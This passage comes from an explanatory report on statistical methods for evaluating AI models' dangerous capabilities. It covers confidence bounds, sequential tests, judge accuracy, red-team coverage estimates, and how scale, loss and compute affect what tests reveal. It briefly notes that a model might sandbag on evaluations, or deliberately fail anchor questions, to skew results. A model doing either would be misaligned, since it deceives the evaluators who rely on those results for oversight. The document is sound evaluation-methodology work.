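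| Scoring | The marking rubric, the judge's exact version, and how people check its marks |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 300 attempts, whatever the results |

A published procedure also has to include the material given to the auditor to read. Slater and colleagues scored the same target 1.7 or 6.1 depending on that material.

*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators mark them. Marking should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. Evaluators should number each version of a test and keep full logs. Ideally, they agree on the experiments and a draft of the report before they receive the model.

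A small change in test procedure can change how two models compare. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question. Its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran both models on their recommended version, which requires selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

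Some evaluators try to make results repeatable by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Answers can still vary because of how the provider's computers group requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so also changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer to a yes-or-no question 40% of the time. At temperature zero it would always give the wrong answer, and the test would miss an ability that an attacker could find by asking twice.

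### What no successes can prove

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each try, the chance that it fails n independent tries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Tries without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
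| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.6% |

When a model fails every one of more than about 30 tries, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is close to 3 divided by the number of tries. Twenty straight failures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a model that succeeds one time in eight would produce them about 7% of the time.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, repeated each task at least eight times because a single run can miss a failure. On one task, a Mistral model did damage in 4 of 16 runs. If its true rate is 25%, a single run would miss the problem 75% of the time, and eight runs would miss it 10% of the time.

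The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but the messages in an adaptive search are not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a campaign in which an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, counts as one try. To make a second independent try, evaluators have to start a new campaign with a different tester or random seed and no shared notes. If five independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a sixth would succeed is 45%.

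Few evaluators can afford 59 expert campaigns, let alone 299. They can get more from a handful by showing that a campaign rarely misses a capability that is there. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If q₁ is the chance that a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

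(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models (q₁) and 10% of safe ones (q₀), one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If q₀ is 85%, perhaps because the judge counts textbook facts as dangerous help, one failure reduces those odds by only a third. So q₁ alone doesn't show how much a failure should lower the odds.

The control also needs enough runs, because nine successes in ten campaigns against the reference model are consistent with a true rate as low as 61%. And q₁ will be too high if the reference model shows its ability more readily than the new model does, for example because the new model is sandbagging. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them.

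### Making danger the hypothesis to reject

A statistical test starts from a default hypothesis and rejects it only when the results would be unlikely if it were true. In many experiments, the default is that there is no effect. If evaluators of dangerous capabilities likewise assume by default that a model lacks the capability, a weak test favours release because it is more likely to miss a capability the model has.

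Suppose evaluators assume by default that a model succeeds at most 1% of the time, and the model succeeds once in 20 tries. A model with a 1% success rate would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, so the evaluators can't reject their assumption. They could truthfully report no significant evidence of danger, although the true rate could be as high as 22%. They would have been even less likely to find such evidence with ten tries.

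In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the test by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold. Evaluators clear the model only if they can reject that assumption. With a threshold of 10%, no successes in 20 tries isn't enough, because a model at the threshold would produce that result 12% of the time. No successes in 29 tries is enough. Testing less therefore makes it harder to clear a model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited conclusions that a capability was absent came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims.

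A small test will often fail to clear an acceptable model. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 44% chance of at least one success in 29 tries. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running 89 tries and clearing any model with four successes or fewer. The 2% model would then pass about 97% of the time, while a model at the 10% threshold would still pass only 5% of the time.

Testing more capabilities raises the chance of a mistake. If a model is over the threshold for five independent capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, is to divide the 5% by five and run each test at the 1% level. With a threshold of 10%, evaluators would then need 44 tries without a success for each capability instead of 29.

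### When to stop

Evaluators under pressure to meet a release date will want to look at the results as they come in. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate of a two-sided test rises from 5% to about 14%. The rate is less than five times 5% because each look includes the data from earlier ones. If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, a false positive means clearing a dangerous model.

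They can avoid this by looking only once, or by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For five looks, a standard correction is to use a significance level of about 1.6% for each one instead of 5%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a sequential test, which lets evaluators check the results after every try. The evaluators keep a running ratio of the probability of the results for an acceptable model to their probability for a dangerous one. If an acceptable model succeeds 2% of the time and a dangerous one 10%, each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or one fifth. To keep both kinds of error near 5%, evaluators clear the model when the ratio reaches 19 and declare it dangerous when the ratio falls to 1/19.

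A model that never succeeds passes after 35 tries, and each success raises the number of failures needed by about 19. The acceptable model would need a little over 50 tries on average, compared with 89 for the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar saving of up to 40% when the capability is absent. Evaluators have to choose the two rates before they start, because otherwise they could pick a pair that let them stop immediately.

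### Repeated runs and related tasks

Ten runs of each of 100 tasks make 1,000 results, but a model that passes a task once will often pass it again. If N is the total number of runs, m the number of runs per task and ρ the correlation between runs of the same task, the results are worth roughly this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 results give only as much precision as about 182 independent results (1,000/5.5). Evaluators can get much more precision from the same number of runs by spreading them over more tasks.

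| Design | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error of a 50% score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 182 | 3.7 points |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 333 | 2.7 points |
| 500 tasks, 2 runs each | 667 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Even with unlimited runs, the 100 tasks could never count as more than 200 independent results. Repeating tasks still has another use. Princeton researchers, who ran every task five times in a study of 14 models, explain in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that repeats show whether a model always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably. An evaluator trying to rule out a capability should worry more about unpredictable failures, because an attacker can try again.

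Different questions can be related as well. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, so the questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families and typically runs eight attempts at each task, so its results are related within both tasks and families. To calculate its confidence intervals, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and measures how much the time horizon varies.

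Ignoring how test items are related makes a result with no successes look stronger than it is. If 300 harmful requests are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and a model always treats the ten wordings alike, no successes in 300 gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate, not 1%.

NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the first design in the table, the standard error is 1.1 points for the exact 100 tasks but 3.7 points for all tasks like them. The larger figure, which includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, is the right one for a changing test because the next model will get different tasks.

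The same NIST publication recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 frontier models, this method gave narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages did. The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

### Linking versions with anchor questions

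When a test gets new questions, models may score higher only because the new questions are easier. Evaluators can't reliably prevent this by asking question writers to match the difficulty of the old questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for models.

Anchor questions, which appear in both versions of a test, help compare scores across the versions. Suppose an older model scored 60% on the January version and a new model scored 60% on the June version. On the 40 shared questions, the older model got 20 right and the new one got 28. The new model is probably better, and the other June questions are probably harder than the other January questions.

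Forty questions are barely enough to show that a 20-point difference between the two anchor models' scores is real. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 10.7 points. But models tend to struggle with the same questions, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 7.6 points, and the difference is clearly larger than chance would explain.

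Item response theory can then put all the June questions on the January scale. The evaluator keeps the anchors' difficulties fixed and estimates the new questions' difficulties relative to them. A capability threshold set at an ability of 2 in January would mean the same in June, as long as some anchors have difficulties near 2.

Anchors have to stay secret for longer than other questions. If a model has memorised them, it will do better on the anchors than on the rest, and the evaluator will conclude that the new questions are harder than they are. Scores on those questions will then overstate ability. If a model deliberately fails the anchors, the new questions will seem easier than they are, and scores will understate ability. An evaluator can look for anchors that have become much easier or harder relative to the others, and replace a few anchors in every version. If the older model is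 still available, the evaluator can also run it on the new questions as a check.

### Checking the judges

Changing the judge can change the results even when the rubric stays fixed. In SSP-Bench, the two judges scored the same responses from one model at 26% and 86% for safety.

Scoring mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, describes an automatic scorer that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that scorers that look for particular words catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses. If 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, such a scorer would flag 9 of them and 297 harmless ones, so only about 3% of the flagged responses would be real successes.

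When a test is meant to rule out a capability, a judge that misses successes is more dangerous than one that flags harmless responses. If the judge catches 80% of successes, finding none in 299 tries puts the upper bound on the success rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. Overall agreement with human markers can hide this problem, because when 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls every response harmless agrees with them 99% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to report how often the judge misses successes separately from how often it flags harmless responses.

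Testers can check a language model's marking by having people mark a random sample of the same responses. The International Network's guidance calls for this whenever a language model is the judge, and suggests using the sample to correct the score as well. Suppose the judge marks 12% of 2,000 answers as successes. On a random 200 of them, it marks 11% as successes and the human markers 15%. The gap is 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 4 = 16%. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and its margin of error includes the uncertainty from having only 200 human marks.

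Human markers need checking too. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers form their own view of each task before they could use the automatic analysis, which made them less likely to copy its mistakes. The engineers and the AI reviewers still disagreed about some tasks, and their reasons overlapped in 74% of cases. However, "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task.

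If the judge model changes between two versions of a test, evaluators should also have the new judge score the old responses. They can do this only if they kept the logs.

### Estimating what two teams missed

An open-ended search has no list of questions, so evaluators don't know what share of the failures they have found. They can estimate it by having two teams search independently and using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second group and count how many have tags.

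Suppose one team finds 30 ways to make a model give dangerous help, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures, its 24 are 40% of the total, and the total is

30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

Together, the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different failures, so about 18 remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version of the formula, due to Chapman, that works better with small numbers:

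(30 + 1) × (24 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 59.

The standard error is about eight, so even if the method's assumptions hold, anywhere from almost none to more than 30 failures could remain.

The main assumption behind the estimate is that all failures are equally easy to find. In practice, some are obvious and others take an unusual idea to find. Both teams find the obvious ones, so their lists overlap more and the estimate of total failures is too low.

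Suppose a model has 200 failures, 27 easy to find and 173 hard. Each team finds 18 of the easy ones. The first team also finds 12 hard ones and the second finds 6, so their totals are again 30 and 24. By chance, they would share about 12 easy failures and probably no hard ones, so the estimate would still be 60. That estimate implies that 18 failures are left to find, but the true number would be 158.

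Teams that use the same tools, read the same papers or rely on the same AI tester will also find too many of the same failures, so the estimate is usually better read as a minimum. It can be too high if the teams divide up the work, with one searching biology and the other chemistry, because they will then share few findings. False findings also inflate it. If six failures on each list were judging errors that the other team didn't make, the corrected lists would have 24 and 18 entries, and the estimate would fall from 60 to 36.

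With three or more teams, evaluators can estimate how much pairs of teams tend to find the same things. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) explains that the usual models must still assume no extra dependence among all the teams together. Other methods assume a limit on this dependence and give a range instead of a single number. The same paper reports that researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate the completeness of a language model's security audit. Another study used several AI judges to count labelling errors, but its intervals, though valid, were too wide to be more useful than the raw count.

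A small estimate of the number of undiscovered failures is not enough for a rule-out, because even one such failure could give an attacker a working method. A large estimate is more useful because it shows that the search stopped too early.

### What guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, that covers defining what a test is for, running it, and analysing and reporting the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement.

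In its guidance, the International Network suggests that evaluators use a handful of a test's questions to explore, 70–80% to improve prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. With 100 tasks, that would leave about 25 for the final score, and if the model succeeded on none of them, the upper bound on its success rate would be 11%. The network says that the percentages are only a starting point and that a large question bank needs a smaller share for practice.

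Little of this guidance covers tests that change for each model. The network's document leaves out red-teaming, building new tests and interpreting results. A second NIST draft from August, AI 200-2, is more relevant. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations that build their own tests.

### What published reports contain

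Public reports fall well short of these recommendations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The reports omitted at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompting settings, for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

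Reports on dangerous capabilities are more detailed but have similar gaps. Reed and colleagues used a checklist called STREAM to compare the chemical and biological tests in three 2025 reports, for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and seven were not even partly met by any. None of the reports fully described how the developers tried to get the model's best performance, or specified which results would have changed the conclusion. On the virology test, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores, which the other two developers included.

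In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about missing conditions. OpenAI had cited its models' limited success on professional-level hacking challenges as a reason to rule out dangerous ability. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been too high.

A report can give exact numbers and still omit the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience than the share of prompts that produced a harmful response. Kaur cites the document for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not say how many of those were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact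 count and an exact total, and no information about how related the results were.

Error bars can also mislead. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that AI companies usually draw bars that extend one standard error on each side of the estimate. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval would be almost twice as wide.

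### Secrecy and outside replication

If evaluators publish their questions, anyone can repeat the test, but developers may train on the questions. Publishing questions about weapons could also be dangerous. If evaluators keep the questions private, however, outsiders have to trust the result.

Publishing the procedure solves part of this problem. A second evaluator can then draw new tasks from the same kind of source, follow the same rules, and check whether the results agree within their margins of error. If a model succeeds on 14 of 100 independent tasks in one evaluation and 22 of 100 in the other, the eight-point difference has a standard error of 5.4 points, so the results are consistent. But with samples this small, the results would often seem consistent even if one evaluator's tasks were somewhat easier.

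Evaluators can also release a small part of the test. Reed and colleagues argue that one example question shows readers what kind of question a private benchmark contains while keeping most of the benefit of secrecy. METR has made some of its tasks public, and leaving them out changes the 50% time horizon by only 5–10% for most models. Outsiders can run the public tasks, but too few of them are long enough to reproduce the time horizons of the best models.

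Evaluators can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file and the written procedure before testing begins. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the questions. When the evaluators retire the test and release the file, anyone can recompute its fingerprint and confirm that nobody changed the questions or the rules after seeing the results. This doesn't help with questions too dangerous ever to release.

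When a test's questions can't be published, somebody trustworthy has to see them in private. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds details for security reasons can substitute a statement from an outside party. A government body can also hold the questions and run the models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. This gives every developer the same hidden test, but outsiders still can't check the questions or the marking. A second institution with access to both could rerun the procedure and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion.

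## Testing for capabilities that appear only at scale

Even a sound, repeatable procedure measures a model's capabilities only at the scale of the test. After release, people may run the model for longer, in larger teams and far more often, and the developer will train a larger successor. "Scale" can refer to any of these changes, and pre-release tests can sample some of them better than others.

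| Kind of scale | What a test before release can sample | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Smaller models and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) | The next, larger model, until it exists |
| More computing per task | A range of budgets, up to what the testers can afford | Larger budgets, which become affordable as prices fall |
| Many agents together | Small teams, or one or two large runs | Thousands of agents interacting for weeks |
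| Many users or attempts | Thousands of attempts that testers choose | Millions of attempts that users and attackers choose |

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected abilities that small language models lack and large ones have. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) describes the typical shape of the graphs: as the computing used in training grows, performance stays trivial, then at some point rises sharply. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Wei later wrote in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that such jumps are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, a developer could find no dangerous capabilities in a series of models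 and then train a larger one that has them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose the right answer to a multiplication problem is 5,628, and a small model writes 1,940 while a larger one writes 5,623. An exact-match rule gives both zero, although the larger model has three of the four digits right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Finally, they produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a similarly strict rule.

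Wei replies that people usually want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* makes a related objection, quoting an older remark that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with how well it predicted a standard collection of text.

Some evidence suggests that the scoring rule doesn't fully explain why some capabilities appear only at scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even with scoring rules that gave partial credit.

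The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a better measure often reveals steady progress underneath a jump in capability. That helps evaluators predict the jump, but the jump is just as dangerous, because a small improvement may be all an attacker needs to turn a nearly working weapon into a working one.

### Why whole-task tests give little warning

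If a model must complete 20 steps to carry out an attack, and it has the same independent chance s of completing each one, its chance of carrying out the attack is s²⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack | Chance that 20 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 79% |
| 85% | 4% | 45% |
| 90% | 12% | 7% |
| 95% | 36% | Less than 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | Almost zero |

Improving the success rate per step from 80% to 85% adds less than three percentage points to the success rate for the whole attack, while improving it from 90% to 95% adds 24. An evaluator who runs only the whole attack, 20 times per model, will probably see no successes from the 80% model. If she tests the 95% model next, she will see about seven. Skill at individual steps improved gradually, but her test could hardly detect the progress until most of it had happened.

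A test of single steps would have detected the improvement early. On 100 separate steps, an 80% score has a standard error of four points, so the evaluator could easily distinguish a model that completes 80% of steps from one that completes 95%. The jump on AISI's Zero Energy range, from no successes to success in every completed run, may have happened in a similar way, since the older model already did well on separate hacking challenges.

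Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. A model's score depends on whether it assigns the right option a higher probability than every wrong one. If its probability for the right answer rises from 25% to 35% while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 30% to 40%, it has improved but still gets the question wrong.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Training small models on a task can give earlier warning that larger models will be able to do it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that this extra training makes an ability appear in smaller models. They trained models of several sizes on varying amounts of task data and recorded the size at which performance rose above chance. That size was larger when they used less data. They fitted a curve to these results and extended it to the case of no extra training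 to predict the size at which ordinary models would gain the ability.

The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability. A fourfold increase may cover the next training run, but probably not the one after it. The method also needs training examples of the task. For a dangerous task, the developer would have to collect worked examples of the behavior it is trying to prevent, or use a harmless substitute that may behave differently.

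Forecasters can also use trends across many models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by checking how well each would have predicted known results. Some methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers, and then convert it into a benchmark score.

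"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" used a two-step method to predict that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The best score that February was 80.9%, so the forecast was fairly good for one made a year ahead. But faulty questions had lowered the benchmark's realistic ceiling to about 84%, and a trend line can't account for faults nobody has found yet. A trend line also needs past scores above zero, which evaluators don't have for an ability no model has shown.

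### Pretraining loss as an early measure

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

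Loss improves smoothly where task scores jump because, as in the 20-step attack, small gains at each step can add up to a large difference over a long answer. If the loss per token falls from 0.90 to 0.76, a typical 20-token passage becomes e^(0.14 × 20), or about 16, times as likely.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a shared measure for comparing developers' models and informing safety standards. He argues that most AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

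OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed, held-out dataset from its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

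Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A developer can measure loss before a model has learned to use tools or follow instructions, so a limit based on loss could stop a training run before anyone had a finished model to test.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. It can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives Kaplan's figures, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic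 Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, next to Epoch AI's published scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index score | Epoch AI's score and confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |

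GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch AI's. On Epoch AI's scale, 18 points is about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4 (March 2023) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Epoch AI's intervals for GPT-4o and o3 don't overlap, so the difference doesn't come from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

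Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. So a developer can't assume a new model lacks a capability just because an older model with the same loss lacked it. If o3's developer had relied on that comparison with GPT-4o, it would have greatly underestimated o3's capabilities.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress isn't reflected in loss for reasoning models whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, about half of the progress wouldn't be reflected in loss, and a limit that applied only to pretraining might lead developers to shift more effort to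 reinforcement learning.

Pachocki acknowledges the problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that his article names:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability.
- Loss omits progress outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go.

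Larsen and colleagues add that a company could make its model's loss look worse on purpose. A model that never produces the letter Z gives some tokens a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit because slower progress would be useful even if the measure were incomplete.

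The recent acceleration is also less certain than the fitted lines suggest. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss, and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape. He also quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is the main weakness of using loss to test for dangerous capabilities. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to test a model again, but evaluators can't tell from it which test to run.

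### More computing per task

Loss also doesn't measure how much a model gains from thinking for longer. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the token budget 20-fold, to 50 million, lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon about sevenfold, to 14 hours.

The horizon therefore grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.65 (ln 7 / ln 20). If this relationship held for another 20-fold increase, to a billion tokens, the horizon would reach about 98 hours. This estimate extrapolates from two points, and the curve could level off well before a billion tokens, although it had not done so at 50 million.

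An attacker could cheaply find out whether a model has capabilities that appear only with a larger token budget. A 50-million-token run cost AISI about $10 on average, so a billion-token run might cost around $200. At that price, running all 71 tasks in AISI's suite five times each would cost about $71,000 per model, compared with about $3,550 for 50-million-token runs. Testers can save money by using the largest budget only on tasks that the model nearly solved with a smaller one, but they would then miss any task on which the model makes no visible progress until late in the run.

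If the cost of running a model falls tenfold in the years after its release, an attack that was too expensive for testers to try may become affordable. A curve of performance against tokens from an older model may also not apply to a newer one, since AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens.

### Many agents working together

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had found an unknown enzyme system whose DNA repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The new system's function was not yet known. Around 950 agents searched a massive DNA database, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). If each agent worked for a full day, the search would equal about 2.6 years of continuous work by one agent. Anthropic's scientists gave only high-level direction, according to the company's *Claude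 discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

It is unclear how much the number of agents contributed. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single agent noticed the repeats.

Suppose the discovery did depend on one agent noticing something unusual, and each agent had one chance in 1,000 of doing so. The chance that at least one of 950 independent agents would notice is

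1 − 0.999⁹⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of making a discovery, ten agents would have about a 1% chance of making it at least once. An evaluator who tested a single agent would almost certainly conclude that the model couldn't make the discovery. In a search like this, extra agents act mainly as extra attempts, so testers can estimate the benefit by running one agent many times and counting successes. Testers also need a way to recognise the one useful result among hundreds of useless ones. A large team of agents has to do the same, so the success rate of its best agent overstates what the team can do.

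Cooperation is much harder to predict from single runs. Agents may divide up a long task, check each other's work or pass on a method one of them has found. They may also repeat each other's mistakes. Separate runs can also interact by accident, as when agents in AISI's July incident used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A test that wiped everything between runs would not have revealed this interaction.

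The simplest test of cooperation is to give teams of one, ten and 100 agents the same task and the same total number of tokens. If the larger teams do better, dividing the work helps. If they do better only when each agent has its own full budget, the gain may come from the extra computing. Anthropic's search is good evidence that nearly 1,000 agents can produce an interesting result together, but it had no such comparison group, so it doesn't show that a smaller team would have failed.

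### Many users and attempts

If a model behaves dangerously in one of every 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that the behaviour appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

If a model shows a behaviour in one of every 1,000 conversations, a developer that runs 100 attempts will probably not see it. Over a million conversations after release, the developer should expect about 1,000 cases, even though neither the model nor the rate of the behaviour has changed.

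Two models can both give dangerous help in an average of one in 1,000 responses but pose different risks. One might have the same small chance of helping whatever the prompt, while the other might always help with one prompt in 1,000 and never with the rest. An attacker who repeats a single prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once with the first model. Repeating a failed prompt doesn't help with the second, but an attacker who finds a prompt that works can use it every time and share it. Evaluators therefore need to know how the risk varies between prompts as well as its average.

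### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

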